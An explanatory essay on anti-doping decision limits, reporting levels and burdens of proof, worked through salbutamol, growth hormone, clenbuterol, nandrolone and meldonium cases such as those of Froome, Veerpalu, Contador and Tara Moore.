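Any reported amount of the runner's steroid is a violation, but for some drugs the rules allow a limited amount in the urine, so the laboratory has to measure it. One is salbutamol, an asthma drug that athletes inhale. According to WADA (2018), a normal inhaled dose has no known effect on performance, but an excessive or swallowed dose can act as a stimulant or an anabolic agent. WADA therefore permits inhaled salbutamol up to a maximum dose and uses the concentration in urine to identify athletes who may have taken more.

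### From threshold to decision limit

The threshold for salbutamol is 1,000 nanograms per milliliter of urine (ng/mL). A laboratory that measures 1,010 cannot be confident that the true concentration is above 1,000, because measuring the same urine again, there or in another laboratory, would give a slightly different result. This spread in results is the measurement uncertainty. Chemists usually express it as a standard deviation, called the combined standard uncertainty, which includes the errors from every step, such as measuring out the urine and calibrating the instrument.

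WADA allows for this by adding a margin, the guard band, to the threshold, and the total is the decision limit. The formula comes from WADA's Technical Document on Decision Limits, which has an edition dated 1 January 2026 according to German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances*:

Decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × maximum permitted combined standard uncertainty

WADA sets the maximum uncertainty for each drug, and laboratories must measure at least that precisely. For salbutamol, the maximum is 100 ng/mL, which gives a guard band of 164.5 ng/mL. Adding that to the threshold of 1,000 ng/mL gives 1,164.5 ng/mL. WADA then rounds up to two significant figures, as the Sports Integrity Initiative noted of the 2019 edition, so the limit is 1,200 ng/mL.

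The 1.645 comes from the bell curve that repeated measurements roughly follow, in which about 5 percent of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations above the true value. Suppose the runner has asthma and her urine contains exactly 1,000 ng/mL, the most the rules allow. A laboratory with the maximum uncertainty would get a result above 1,164.5 about 5 percent of the time, and above 1,200 about 2.3 percent of the time. If its uncertainty were only 50 ng/mL, its result would exceed 1,200 about once in 30,000 measurements. The calculation is one-sided because only an overestimate can lead to a false accusation. An athlete below the threshold is at even less risk.

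Because of the guard band, some athletes who are over the threshold also pass. If the runner's true concentration were 1,100, the measured result would exceed 1,200 only about 16 percent of the time at the maximum uncertainty. Nissen-Meyer and colleagues point out that a higher limit produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

The share of reported athletes who are innocent need not be 5 percent, because it depends on how many athletes are close to the threshold and how many are far above it. Suppose 10 athletes are far above the threshold and 200 are exactly at it. At a 5 percent error rate, laboratories would report all 10 of the first group and about 10 of the second, so about half the reports would be wrong. With the same test and the same limit but only 20 athletes at the threshold, about one report in 11 would be wrong.

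Laboratories correct separately for concentrated urine. A dehydrated athlete produces less urine, so the same dose of salbutamol gives a higher reading. Since 1 March 2018 laboratories have been able to raise the limit according to the sample's specific gravity, its density relative to water. In its simplest form, the correction compares the sample with a reference value of 1.020. If the runner's urine has a specific gravity of 1.028, the laboratory multiplies 1,200 by 0.028/0.020, or 1.4, for an adjusted limit of 1,680. A reading of 1,500 would then be acceptable, although it would have been an adverse finding before the change.

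Neither adjustment allows for differences in how people excrete the same dose, so a laboratory can measure the urine perfectly and still not know how much the athlete inhaled.

### Chris Froome's salbutamol result

This was the main problem in the case of Chris Froome, the British cyclist who won the Vuelta a España, a three-week race, in September 2017. A sample he gave on 7 September contained 2,000 ng/mL of salbutamol, according to Canadian Cycling Magazine's *UCI clears Chris Froome of salbutamol case* (2018). Cycling's international federation, the UCI, notified him on 20 September, and the result leaked to the press in December. Froome kept racing while the case was open. The Independent's *Chris Froome cleared of failed drugs test* (2018) reported that some rivals objected and others considered a boycott.

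WADA adjusted Froome's reading for specific gravity by the same factor of 1.4 as in the runner's example. The adjusted reading, 1,428, was still 19 percent over the limit. The correction came into force almost six months after his test.

The rules at the time allowed 1,600 micrograms of inhaled salbutamol over 24 hours, with no more than 800 in any 12. Froome had to show that a dose within those limits could have produced the reading. Athletes in some other cases had done this with a controlled pharmacokinetic study, in which the athlete takes a known dose and the laboratory measures how much appears in the urine. Froome instead relied on his 21 tests during the Vuelta, which his experts used to show that his excretion varied significantly even when he took steady, low doses. He had also raised his dose sharply around the time of the contested test to treat a chest infection.

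Until WADA received Chris Froome's full explanation on 4 June 2018, it thought he should do a controlled study and, if necessary, face disciplinary proceedings. It then accepted that a study could not recreate the conditions of the test, when he was ill, dehydrated, increasing his dose and halfway through a long race. It concluded that the result was not inconsistent with a permitted dose and told the UCI on 28 June. The UCI closed the case on 2 July, days before the Tour de France began, and WADA said it would not appeal.

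In *Q&A response to public comments on the proceedings involving Mr. Froome*, the UCI explained that it had relied mainly on WADA's advice, because WADA wrote the salbutamol rules and had access to unpublished studies that neither the UCI nor Froome had seen. The UCI said that continuing a case after WADA had found no violation was "simply not an option". The two bodies' accounts differed slightly, however. WADA's scientific director had mentioned Froome's other medicines, diet and supplements in interviews, but the UCI considered these factors irrelevant or unsubstantiated and had refused his request for extra tests on his samples to look into them.

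Critics objected to the secrecy. Cyclingnews' *UCI closes salbutamol case against Chris Froome* linked to an anti-doping expert's complaint that the outcome lacked credibility without published evidence. The UCI replied that publishing details of analytical methods and limits could help athletes cheat. WADA said the research teams owned the unpublished data and that it was not allowed to disclose them.

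Other athletes had fared worse than Froome. CAS had ruled against the Italian cyclist Alessandro Petacchi over salbutamol years earlier, and the UCI conceded that his case might have gone differently under the newer rules. CAS (2016) banned the Norwegian skier Martin Johnsrud Sundby for two months. WADA answered that salbutamol cases often end without a sanction. Of the 41 cases completed between 2013 and 2017 in which salbutamol was the only substance, eight ended in acquittal and 21 in suspension. WADA did not say how many of the eight acquitted athletes had done a controlled study, so the figures do not show whether excusing Froome from one was unusual.

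The scientific argument for closing the case is plausible, because a corrected reading 19 percent over a limit that allows only for laboratory error is weak evidence of an overdose in a sick rider whose excretion was known to vary. The process is harder to defend. WADA wrote the limit, judged the exception to it and relied partly on research that nobody else in the case could check. WADA also insisted that the decision "changes nothing about the test or the regime".

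### Growth hormone and reference populations

Salbutamol is synthetic, so an athlete who does not use it has none in their body. Everyone produces growth hormone, however, and the amount in the blood can vary as much as 500-fold within a day, so a limit on the total amount would be useless. WADA's test instead compares different forms of the hormone. The natural hormone is a mixture of several forms in fairly stable proportions, while the injected version contains only one, so an injection raises the ratio of that form to the others.

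Laboratories measure this ratio with two kits, which use different antibodies and have separate limits. For men, WADA's 2010 guidelines set them at 1.81 for kit 1 and 1.68 for kit 2. A violation requires both kits to give results over their limits in both the A and B samples.

WADA had to set these limits by deciding how high a ratio was too high to be natural, because it could not derive them from a permitted amount plus an allowance for measurement error. It measured the ratios in a group of athletes meant to represent clean ones (the reference population), fitted a statistical curve to the results, and looked for the ratio that only one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed. A limit at that point has a specificity of 99.99 percent.

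Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier, challenged these calculations after the International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years over a blood sample taken in January 2011. The March 2013 CAS award describes how WADA set the limits. WADA's first study used 300 samples from the 2009 athletics World Championships and Germany's anti-doping agency. WADA dropped those with too little growth hormone to measure reliably, which left 154 men for kit 1 and 165 for kit 2. The African men tended to have higher ratios than the white men, so WADA calculated separate limits for each group and applied the higher ones to everyone. The published limits therefore came from 45 African men for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

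The lognormal and gamma curves both fitted these ratios, and WADA chose the lognormal because it gave higher limits. Two later studies with more samples were meant to check the result. The lognormal curve did not fit their data, so WADA used the gamma curve and concluded that its limits were, if anything, too generous to dopers.

### Why the panel overturned Veerpalu's ban

The CAS panel accepted that the test was reliable. But FIS also had to prove that the limits were reliable, and the panel found three faults in how WADA had set them.

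WADA had excluded some samples from its studies without enough documentation for the panel to judge whether the exclusions were justified. Excluding a suspicious result may be correct if the athlete was doping. But if the athlete was clean and had a naturally high ratio, excluding the result makes high ratios look rarer than they are and sets the limit too low.

The samples were also too small. Data from 45 men can show directly what ratio about one man in 45 will reach, but the ratio that one man in 10,000 will reach is far outside the data, so any estimate of it depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. The checking studies did not solve this problem for kit 2, because the first added only 38 men and the second, with 352, was not finished when Veerpalu gave his sample.

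The third fault was in WADA's account of the curves. One of its experts had stated that it used the lognormal curve for the published limits, and another told the hearing that this curve also fitted the later data. FIS disclosed the switch to the gamma curve only in its final submission, six months after the hearing. The panel thought the lognormal curve would have given significantly higher limits in the later studies. It accepted that the lognormal curve fitted the later data badly, but was not satisfied that the gamma curve was beyond question. Nobody outside WADA had reviewed the calculations for publication.

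Small errors in specificity matter a lot when few athletes test positive. FIS told the panel that laboratories had reported 12 positives in more than 10,000 tests. About one of those 12 would be a false positive if the specificity was 99.99 percent, and about ten if it was 99.9 percent. FIS argued that at least eight were genuine, since four athletes had admitted using the hormone, one had medical permission and three had accepted the finding. Veerpalu's side replied that athletes may confess to get a shorter ban or because they cannot afford to fight.

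Veerpalu's lowest result, 2.00 on kit 2 in the B sample, was the only one close to its limit. Because the panel could not say how far wrong the limit might be, it could not rule out that this result was negative, and it overturned the ban. But it also said that many factors suggested he had taken growth hormone, and that new studies might confirm, raise or lower the limits.

### Challenging the measurement or the limit

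Veerpalu had also challenged the measurement because the laboratory centrifuged his blood more than 65 hours after collection, although the kit's instructions recommended no more than 60. The panel accepted expert evidence that a delay could only lower the ratio. It also rejected, for lack of evidence, his argument that altitude, hard training or an unusual genetic trait had raised the ratio.

Arguments like these concern only one athlete's sample, whereas an argument that the limit is wrong applies to everyone whose result was compared with it. That argument is much harder for an athlete to make, because laboratories give athletes the documents for their own samples while WADA holds the population data. Veerpalu won partly because FIS had to prove that the limit was sound, but the 2021 Code presumes that it is. Anyone setting a decision limit for an AI test would also need to decide who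 bears the burden of proof.

Other cases could still be prosecuted with the same test and limits after the ruling, although FasterSkier wrote at the time that it had effectively made this impossible. If a limit is somewhat too low, the error matters only to athletes whose results are just above it. The table compares Veerpalu's results with those of two athletes whose cases reached CAS later.

| | Kit 1, A | Kit 1, B | Kit 2, A | Kit 2, B |
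|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 limit for men | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Andrus Veerpalu | 2.62 | 2.73 | 3.07 | 2.00 |
| Patrick Sinkewitz | 2.45 | 3.16 | 2.43 | 2.34 |
| Juha Lallukka | 3.74 | 3.44 | 2.82 | 2.65 |

A German tribunal acquitted Sinkewitz, a professional cyclist, in 2012. Germany's anti-doping agency appealed, and CAS banned him for eight years because it was his second violation (*Eight year suspension imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz*, 2014). The panel asked the experts to leave the limits aside and say whether his ratios showed doping. The agency's experts said the ratios clearly did, while his own said there were not enough data to be certain. The panel sided with the agency's experts, who had more experience of doping analysis. CAS said this was not a borderline case like Veerpalu's.

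The Veerpalu and Sinkewitz cases differ less than CAS suggested. Both of Veerpalu's A results were higher than Sinkewitz's, and the main difference is in one B result, 2.00 against 2.34. The panel also compared Veerpalu's 2.00 with 1.81, which was the limit for kit 1. The correct limit was 1.68, which makes his result look less borderline.

Lallukka, a Finnish cross-country skier, did not dispute his measurements. He relied on the Veerpalu ruling, and two Finnish bodies cleared him because the limits were unreliable. WADA meanwhile commissioned two teams of statisticians, in Montreal and Paris, to do new work on the limits. They analyzed 21,943 results from routine tests between 2009 and 2013, including 5,092 from men for kit 2. They disclosed that they had excluded the results of nine athletes who had admitted doping or accepted their sanctions. They kept contested positives, however extreme,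 which favored athletes because any doped samples among them would raise the limits. A journal accepted their paper after peer review.

In November 2014 CAS (2014) accepted the new study and found that Lallukka had committed a violation. He argued that it was unfair to apply limits published in 2014 to a sample taken in 2011. The panel replied that decision limits are evidence of a violation but do not define one, so new research could support an older case. He also said that he could not afford to pay experts to examine the study, and he offered no evidence against it. CAS had granted him some legal aid but refused his request for more. CAS therefore accepted the new limits without hearing from a statistician on his side.

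The new study left the men's limit for kit 1 at 1.81 and raised the limit for kit 2 from 1.68 to 1.87. The Veerpalu panel had been right to suspect that the kit 2 limit was too low. But his result of 2.00 would also have exceeded the new limit, so all four of his results would still have been positive.

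## Trace findings: clenbuterol in meat and meldonium from past use

Any amount of clenbuterol in an athlete's urine can be a violation. The rules set limits for salbutamol, because athletes may inhale some of it, and for growth hormone, because everyone produces it, but the body does not make clenbuterol and no athlete may use it for performance. The strict rule on clenbuterol caused little trouble while instruments could detect only the amounts left by a deliberate dose. Laboratories can now measure it in picograms per milliliter (pg/mL), a unit 1,000 times smaller than the nanograms per milliliter used for salbutamol, and eating contaminated meat can explain a result at that level.

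Doctors in some countries prescribe clenbuterol for asthma, and athletes take it to lose fat and build muscle. Farmers have given it to cattle to produce leaner meat. The United States banned the practice in 1991 and the European Union in 1996, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative. *Anabolic Agents and Meat Contamination*, guidance from the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), lists China, Mexico and Guatemala as the main places where it continues, and Colombia and Peru as possible ones.

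### What one reading cannot show

Suppose half of the clenbuterol in the body leaves every 36 hours. If the runner took a doping dose that gave a reading of 5,000 pg/mL, her reading would still be about 50 pg/mL ten days later. A contaminated meal the night before the test might also give 50. The molecule is the same in both cases, so the B sample would confirm the drug without showing where it came from.

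Other samples from the same athlete help a little. If the runner tested clean on Monday and showed 50 pg/mL on Tuesday, the trace could not be left over from a dose ten days earlier, but she could still have taken a very small dose on Monday night. A later sample helps less, because a trace from meat and a trace from a pill decline in the same way.

Samples from a whole group can help distinguish contamination from doping. At the 2011 under-17 World Cup in Mexico, FIFA, football's world federation, found clenbuterol in 109 of 208 urine samples, and some of the meat from the team hotels also contained it. Hardly anyone believed that half the players had taken the same drug, and FIFA prosecuted none of them. A laboratory with only one of those 109 samples could not have determined whether the player had doped or eaten contaminated meat.

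### Alberto Contador's steak

The Spanish cyclist Alberto Contador had no group to cite as evidence. He gave a urine sample on 21 July 2010, a rest day in the Tour de France, which he went on to win. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2384 UCI v. Alberto Contador Velasco & RFEC* records that the sample contained 50 pg/mL of clenbuterol. His earlier samples from the race had contained none. His samples from 22, 24 and 25 July contained 16, 7 and 17 pg/mL.

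Contador blamed veal. An acquaintance had bought 3.2 kilograms of it from a butcher in Irún, Spain, and driven it to the team in Pau, France. Contador ate some on the evening of 20 July and more at lunch the next day. The Spanish cycling federation's disciplinary committee acquitted him in February 2011, and the UCI and WADA appealed to CAS.

Nobody disputed that Contador had committed a violation, since the drug was in his urine. To avoid a two-year ban, he had to show on a balance of probability, meaning more likely than not, how it got there and that he was not significantly at fault. But the meat was gone, and nobody had tested the teammates who ate it with him.

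The panel drew on a Swiss law principle that when one side cannot prove something directly, the other side has to explain in detail why it disagrees. UCI and WADA therefore had to offer rival explanations, and they proposed a blood transfusion and a contaminated food supplement. They did not have to prove either one. If the panel could not decide between the theories, Contador would lose.

WADA first used statistics to argue against the meat theory. In 2008, EU countries tested 23,966 cattle for clenbuterol and similar drugs, and at most one (about 0.004 percent) contained clenbuterol. Investigators used ear tags to trace the veal to a slaughterhouse and probably to one Spanish farm. The farmer's brother had a conviction for fattening cattle with clenbuterol in the 1990s, but the panel gave this no weight.

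Contador's statistician, Sheila Bird, replied that a pooled European figure was weak evidence about one slaughterhouse. Only 353 animals there were tested for clenbuterol between 2006 and 2010. All tested negative, but she argued that this could not rule out contamination in as many as one calf in 100. The panel called that figure extreme, with some reason, because if one calf in 100 were contaminated, 353 tests would all be negative only about 3 percent of the time. At one in 200, however, they would all be negative about 17 percent of the time, and one in 200 is still more than 100 times WADA's figure.

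WADA also pointed out that laboratories had reported almost 250 clenbuterol findings in athletes between 2008 and 2010, which made doping look far more common than contaminated beef. This comparison is weaker than it seems because it counts every athlete who tested positive as a doper, although some may have eaten contaminated meat.

By the time of the hearing, UCI and WADA accepted that contaminated meat could produce a reading of 50 pg/mL. The panel still found it very unlikely that this piece of meat had been contaminated. No other athlete was known to have blamed Spanish meat for a clenbuterol finding, and the farmer would have had to slaughter the calf soon after dosing it, which would have wasted the drug and increased his risk of being caught.

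WADA's transfusion theory was that Contador received red blood cells on 20 July and then plasma, the liquid part of blood, on 21 July to disguise the change in his blood values, and that the clenbuterol came from the plasma. His expert said this was possible only if the donor had given blood within 24 hours of finishing a course of 21 large doses. The panel found it odd that people running such a sophisticated scheme would be so careless. It gave no weight to WADA's list of 12 current or former teammates with doping bans, and it noted that neither appellant had been confident enough to charge Contador with a transfusion. It judged the transfusion theory as unlikely as the meat theory.

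The remaining explanation was a contaminated supplement. Contador had sworn he took no supplements between his tests on 20 and 21 July. No teammate had tested positive, and the manufacturers of the team's products said they did not use clenbuterol. The parties knew of one earlier case in which a supplement had contained the drug. The panel thought these precautions reduced the risk but did not remove it, and that supplements had caused many positive tests. It concluded that a contaminated supplement was the most likely of the three explanations.

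CAS therefore banned Contador for two years, concluding that he had probably swallowed the drug by accident in a supplement. Nobody knew which supplement it was or how he came to take it, so he could not show that he had been careful. His defense made this harder, because he could hardly deny taking any supplement that day and also prove that he had chosen one carefully. The Code now has a separate, lighter sanction for contaminated sources, but an athlete still has to establish the source.

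The panel also said, mistakenly, that the athlete's theory would meet the required 51 percent if it was the most likely of several. If three theories have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent, the first is the most likely but still probably wrong. This error would have helped Contador if the panel had ranked the meat theory first. He lost because the panel found another theory more likely, though it had no direct evidence for either.

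CAS ruled on 6 February 2012, more than 18 months after the test. It counted the ban from January 2011 and gave Contador credit for his provisional suspension, so the ban ended on 5 August 2012 (Court of Arbitration for Sport, 2012). He lost his 2010 Tour title and every result after 25 January 2011.

### The 5-nanogram rule

WADA warned athletes about contaminated meat in 2011 but did not change the reporting rule. If a laboratory confirmed clenbuterol in both samples, the anti-doping organization had to bring a case, however plausible the meat explanation was. The best possible outcome for the athlete was a finding of no fault. USADA's *U.S. Track & Field Athlete Cabada Accepts Finding of No Fault* describes one such case, in which the agency investigated and accepted that the athlete was not to blame but still recorded a violation.

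WADA's *Stakeholder Notice regarding meat contamination* (2019) required laboratories, from 1 June 2019, to report clenbuterol below 5 ng/mL as an atypical finding, which leads to an investigation before anyone brings a charge. They still had to report 5 ng/mL or more as an adverse finding.

Under the notice, the organization first asks whether the athlete was recently in Mexico, China or Guatemala and ate meat there, and if so what kind, when, where and how much. It then checks whether the reading fits that meal, given how quickly the body excretes the drug. It also looks at the athlete's other recent samples, in case the trace is left over from a doping dose. If the organization is satisfied that meat was the cause, it brings no case and the athlete keeps her results, although WADA and others can appeal. If it is not satisfied, the case proceeds as usual.

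In 2021 WADA extended the arrangement to three other growth promoters, ractopamine, zilpaterol and zeranol, as Sport Resolutions reported. The new wording also counts a reading of exactly 5 ng/mL as atypical. An athlete with a trace of a drug not on the list, such as the heart medicine trimetazidine, cannot use the arrangement.

Under this system, the athlete no longer has to prove what was in a meal she has already eaten. A WADA spokesperson, quoted in Green Queen's *WADA Issues Warning To 2022 Olympic Athletes About Drug-Contaminated Chinese Meat*, called it "unreasonable to put the burden of proof on the athlete" in countries known for contaminated meat.

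Under the new rule, the laboratory would have reported Contador's sample as atypical, since 5 ng/mL is 100 times his reading. But the first question in the 2019 notice is about three countries, and he had eaten Spanish veal in France. The investigators might well have stopped at that question and charged him. *Meat Contamination* (2025), advice from the International Testing Agency (ITA), names the same three countries and reminds athletes that they are solely responsible for whatever is in their bodies.

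A level high enough to protect people who eat contaminated meat also gives some protection to athletes who take small doses or stop in time. Retests of samples from the 2008 Beijing Olympics found traces of clenbuterol in Jamaican athletes. The German broadcaster ARD disputed the suggestion that meat was the cause, because the organizers and the Jamaican team had both taken precautions over food. Ángel Heredia, a former supplier of performance-enhancing drugs, told ARD that he was certain Jamaican sprinters had used clenbuterol there. Neither his statement nor the traces alone could settle whether they had. Investigating travel, meals and other samples is therefore essential, and the 5 ng/mL level only determines which athletes are investigated.

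### A reporting level is not a decision limit

WADA's minimum reporting levels, unlike its decision limits for salbutamol, are only instructions to laboratories about what to report. A drug remains prohibited below its reporting level, whereas an athlete below the salbutamol threshold has done nothing wrong. For a drug with a minimum reporting level, the laboratory has to estimate the amount rather than measure it precisely.

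The difference matters to an athlete whose result is just over the line. If the runner's estimated reading were 5.2 ng/mL, the comment to Article 3.2.1 of the 2021 Code would bar her from arguing that the true figure might be 4.9. It would also bar her from challenging WADA's choice of level or of which drugs have one. With a decision limit, she could at least try to rebut the presumption that the limit is valid.

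Athletes above and below the reporting level receive very different treatment, and WADA does not have to show anyone outside why the level is 5 rather than 3 or 10. The usual defense of this arrangement, which is correct but incomplete, is that the reporting level is a concession. WADA could have let laboratories report every trace, so an athlete above the level is no worse off than she would have been without it.

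### Tara Moore and the limits of the meat explanation

Tara Moore, a British tennis player, gave a urine sample at a tournament in Bogotá, Colombia, on 6 April 2022. It contained boldenone and nandrolone, two steroids that farmers in Colombia can legally give to cattle. The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), which runs the sport's anti-doping program, suspended her on 27 May.

An independent tribunal cleared Tara Moore in December 2023, along with the Chilean player Barbara Gatica (ITIA's *Independent tribunal clears Tara Moore and Barbara Gatica*). The tribunal was struck by a pattern like the one at the World Cup. Three of the 21 players tested at the tennis tournament had boldenone in their urine, compared with about 0.03 percent in WADA's general figures. The tribunal reasoned that a farmer who had used one steroid could plausibly have used the other too.

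The agency appealed over the nandrolone, for which Moore had no such group. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2024/A/10298 International Tennis Integrity Agency v. Tara Moore* gives the reading as 105 ng/mL of 19-norandrosterone, the main substance into which the body converts nandrolone. The minimum reporting level is 15 ng/mL. The body can produce small amounts naturally, so between 2.5 and 15 ng/mL the laboratory must run a carbon isotope test to see whether the steroid came from outside. Above 15 ng/mL, the laboratory doesn't have to run the test unless the athlete is pregnant.

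Moore argued that the finding was invalid because the laboratory had run the isotope test anyway and it had not shown an outside source. The panel rejected this because the technical documents plainly required the laboratory to report a reading above 15 ng/mL. The isotope result was therefore unnecessary, and Moore still had to explain a reading seven times higher than that level.

The experts for both sides broadly agreed that if beef eaten at breakfast on the day of the test was the cause, it must have contained roughly 1 to 2 milligrams of nandrolone per kilogram. The panel found that this was about 1,000 times the level expected in meat from outside the injection site.

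Earlier meals were even harder to reconcile with Moore's result. Both sides discussed an older study by Debruyckere, in which a volunteer who swallowed 100 micrograms of nandrolone had a reading of 94 ng/mL after four and a half hours and only 2 ng/mL some 18 hours later. The agency calculated that the beef dumplings Moore ate the night before could have added no more than 1 ng/mL. The study also supported her in one respect, since two of five staff members who ate meat bought at random in Ghent, Belgium, tested positive.

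Moore's expert answered that the meat could have come from at or near an injection site, where concentrations are much higher. The panel thought this very unlikely, because slaughterhouse inspectors cut away visibly damaged tissue and mincing would dilute whatever was left. Nobody had measured nandrolone in Colombian meat after farmers used the drug, so the panel relied mainly on a study of boldenone.

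It also noted that the Montreal laboratory had found nandrolone in only one of 1,512 samples from Colombia since 2015, and that sample was hers. This is good evidence that nandrolone in Colombian meat rarely reaches athletes, but weaker evidence that she doped, because it also shows that nandrolone doping is rare among the athletes tested there. The high reading hurt her case the most.

The panel ruled against Moore by majority in 2025. The penalty for this kind of steroid is four years unless the athlete shows she did not intend to dope, and the panel said she could in theory show this without identifying the source. Moore offered a hair test, a polygraph, her clean record and her own testimony. The panel replied that a negative hair test rules out only repeated use, that the polygraph had little value, and that "protestations of innocence" are common among both the guilty and the innocent.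 She received the full four years, with credit for almost 19 months of provisional suspension.

Moore separately sought at least $20 million from the Women's Tennis Association (WTA), which runs the women's professional tour, claiming that it had failed to warn players about meat in Colombia. That dispute went to a private arbitrator under the American Arbitration Association rather than to CAS. According to *WTA Says Player Can't Rehash Failed Doping Defense* (Setty, 2026), the arbitrator found that she could not reopen the question of her violation and rejected the claim. She then asked a federal court in New York to set aside the decision. Law360's *Moore v. WTA Tour, Inc* (2026) lists the case under Judge Andrew Carter.

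Carter refused in September 2026. Gulf News' *British tennis player's £15m damages claim against WTA dismissed* reports that he found no sufficient legal grounds for her challenge. Some coverage made it sound as though he had upheld the ban, including the headline of Hanson (2026), *Tennis Pro Tara Moore Loses Bid To Nix WTA Doping Ban*, although the article's text correctly describes a refusal to vacate her arbitration loss to the WTA. The court reviewed the American award on damages, not the CAS award, and did not decide whether the nandrolone came from meat.

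In February 2026 the Mexican Open took a simpler approach and told players that its restaurant would not serve meat, according to Front Office Sports' *Tennis Pro Sues WTA for $20M*.

### Meldonium: a legal dose and a later test

In meldonium cases, athletes often agreed that they had taken the drug, and the dispute was about when. Meldonium is a heart medicine developed in Latvia and widely sold in Russia and other former Soviet countries. WADA monitored its use among athletes in 2015 and announced that autumn that it would ban the drug from 1 January 2016. Positive tests followed almost immediately, with more than 170 by mid-April.

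Many of those athletes said they had stopped taking meldonium before the ban. A charge of presence depends on the date of the sample, so a runner who took her last pill in December could commit a violation in January without having taken anything prohibited at the time. Whether this had happened in a particular case depended on how long the drug stays in the body, and WADA had banned meldonium without good data on that.

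The World Anti-Doping Agency issued a notice on meldonium in April 2016 that sorted cases by concentration and date. A reading above 15 micrograms per milliliter (µg/mL) indicated use after the ban. For samples taken before 1 March, cases with readings between 1 and 15 µg/mL had to wait for studies of how the body excretes the drug. Below 1 µg/mL, a panel could find that the athlete was not at fault. A second notice, on 30 June, widened the lenient range for the early samples and extended some leniency to very low readings until the end of September.

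The excretion studies supported the athletes' point. Most of a dose leaves the body quickly, but a small part stays in the tissues, including red blood cells, and can appear in urine for weeks or months. A low reading in January or February 2016 was therefore consistent with a last dose in 2015, but, as with clenbuterol, it did not prove the athlete's account.

The most famous meldonium case was about how carefully the athlete had checked the rules, not when she had taken the drug. The Russian tennis player Maria Sharapova tested positive at the Australian Open in January 2016, at about 120 µg/mL, far above the highest band. She admitted taking meldonium during the tournament. She had used it for ten years under the brand name Mildronate and said she did not know it had been added to the prohibited list. A tennis tribunal banned her for two years, and CAS reduced this to 15 months in October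 2016 because it did not consider her fault significant.

### Repairing a rule after cases have begun

In both episodes, WADA first enforced a rule that could punish athletes for innocent exposure, then softened it after positive tests had shown the problem. It issued its first meldonium notice within four months of the ban, early enough to help athletes in the many cases that were still open. The clenbuterol rule came almost nine years after Contador's test. The meldonium notices were meant to be temporary, because eventually no athletes would still have traces from 2015. Meat contamination is a continuing problem, so it needed a lasting rule.

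WADA could have avoided much of the meldonium trouble by commissioning excretion studies during the monitoring year, or by delaying enforcement for low readings from the start. Clenbuterol is harder to judge in hindsight, because instruments improved gradually and traces in athletes' urine were rare at first. But by the end of 2011, WADA had the results from Mexico and had warned athletes about meat, which seems to have been enough evidence to let organizations investigate first.

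Athletes whose cases had already ended gained little from either change. Under the 2021 Code, a change to the Prohibited List or to a Technical Document about a listed substance does not apply to earlier cases unless the change expressly provides for it. When a new edition of the Code has milder rules, athletes may ask for a reduced ban only if they are still serving it when the edition takes effect.

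There are practical reasons not to reopen old cases. Years later, nobody can reconstruct what an athlete ate, and the laboratory may have thrown the urine away. Reopening a case can also harm someone else, such as Andy Schleck, the runner-up who received Contador's 2010 Tour title. And if a sport revised old results with every new Technical Document, its results would never be final.

But these reasons apply better to a change of policy than to the correction of a mistake. If WADA decided tomorrow to permit a drug, athletes who broke the old rule would have little to complain about. An athlete who ate contaminated beef in Mexico in 2010, however, could test positive just as easily as one who ate it after June 2019, but only the second could expect an investigation before a charge.

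The new rule guarantees athletes only an inquiry, so the earlier athletes could not reasonably expect an automatic acquittal. But WADA could have identified past clenbuterol cases below 5 ng/mL in which the athlete had recently been in one of the named countries, and let those athletes ask for the same inquiry. Even without reallocating medals and titles, clearing an athlete's record would have had practical value, because a second violation normally brings a much longer ban.

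## Who must prove what, and to what standard

Contador accepted that clenbuterol was in his urine and argued only about how it got there. An athlete who disputes the laboratory result itself faces Article 3 of the Code, which sets out who must prove what. WADA's marked-up copy shows that the 2027 edition leaves the rules on test methods and laboratories unchanged but adds two comments restricting the evidence and arguments athletes can use.

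| Question | Who must prove it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Did the athlete break a rule? | The organization | Comfortable satisfaction |
| Is a test method or decision limit unsound, although WADA approved it? | The athlete | Balance of probability |
| Did the laboratory depart from its standard? | The athlete | Balance of probability |
| Could that departure have caused the finding? | The athlete | "Could reasonably have caused" |
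| Can the organization show that it did not? | The organization | Comfortable satisfaction |

The anti-doping organization may prove its case by "any reliable means". In *CAS 2005/A/884 Tyler Hamilton v. United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA)* (2006), which concerned a cyclist accused of a blood transfusion, the Court of Arbitration for Sport interpreted this phrase as giving agencies great leeway, as long as they satisfy the panel that their evidence is reliable. The panel may hold it against an athlete if she refuses a timely request to appear at the hearing and answer questions.

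One of the new comments rules out lie-detector results as reliable scientific evidence. CAS panels had differed on this, as Contador's panel thought his polygraph added some force to his denial, while Moore's panel gave hers little value.

### Challenging the method

Panels presume that a test method or decision limit is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after consulting the relevant scientists, or if it has been peer reviewed. The presumption can therefore cover a method that nobody outside WADA's consultation has reviewed. The runner could argue that WADA never held a proper consultation, or that the method is unsound anyway.

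The runner must first tell WADA that she is making the challenge and why. Once WADA has her notice and the case file, it has ten days to join the case as a party, submit arguments as an outsider or provide evidence. If the case is before CAS and WADA asks for a scientific expert to assist the panel, the panel must appoint one. Article 3 does not give the runner the same right to have an expert appointed.

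WADA has good reason to want to take part, because a ruling against a method could affect every athlete tested with it. A federation may also defend the science badly, as the skiing federation did in Veerpalu's case. But the runner then faces the organization that approved the method and has to pay for her own experts.

### Challenging the laboratory

Panels also presume that an accredited laboratory followed the International Standard for Laboratories, because it has to pass inspections and analyze test samples correctly. WADA gives athletes a three-step way to rebut this presumption.

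Suppose the standard required the laboratory to run a clean control before the runner's sample, and the records suggest that it did not. The runner first has to show that the laboratory probably skipped the control. She then has to show that this could reasonably have caused the positive result, perhaps because the instrument still held steroid from an earlier sample. A comment in the Code describes this as a somewhat lower standard than balance of probability, so she does not have to show that contamination was likely. The federation must then prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the missing control did not cause the result. It could do so with a B analysis that included every control and found the same steroid. The runner's best chance is therefore to find a mistake that could have affected both samples.

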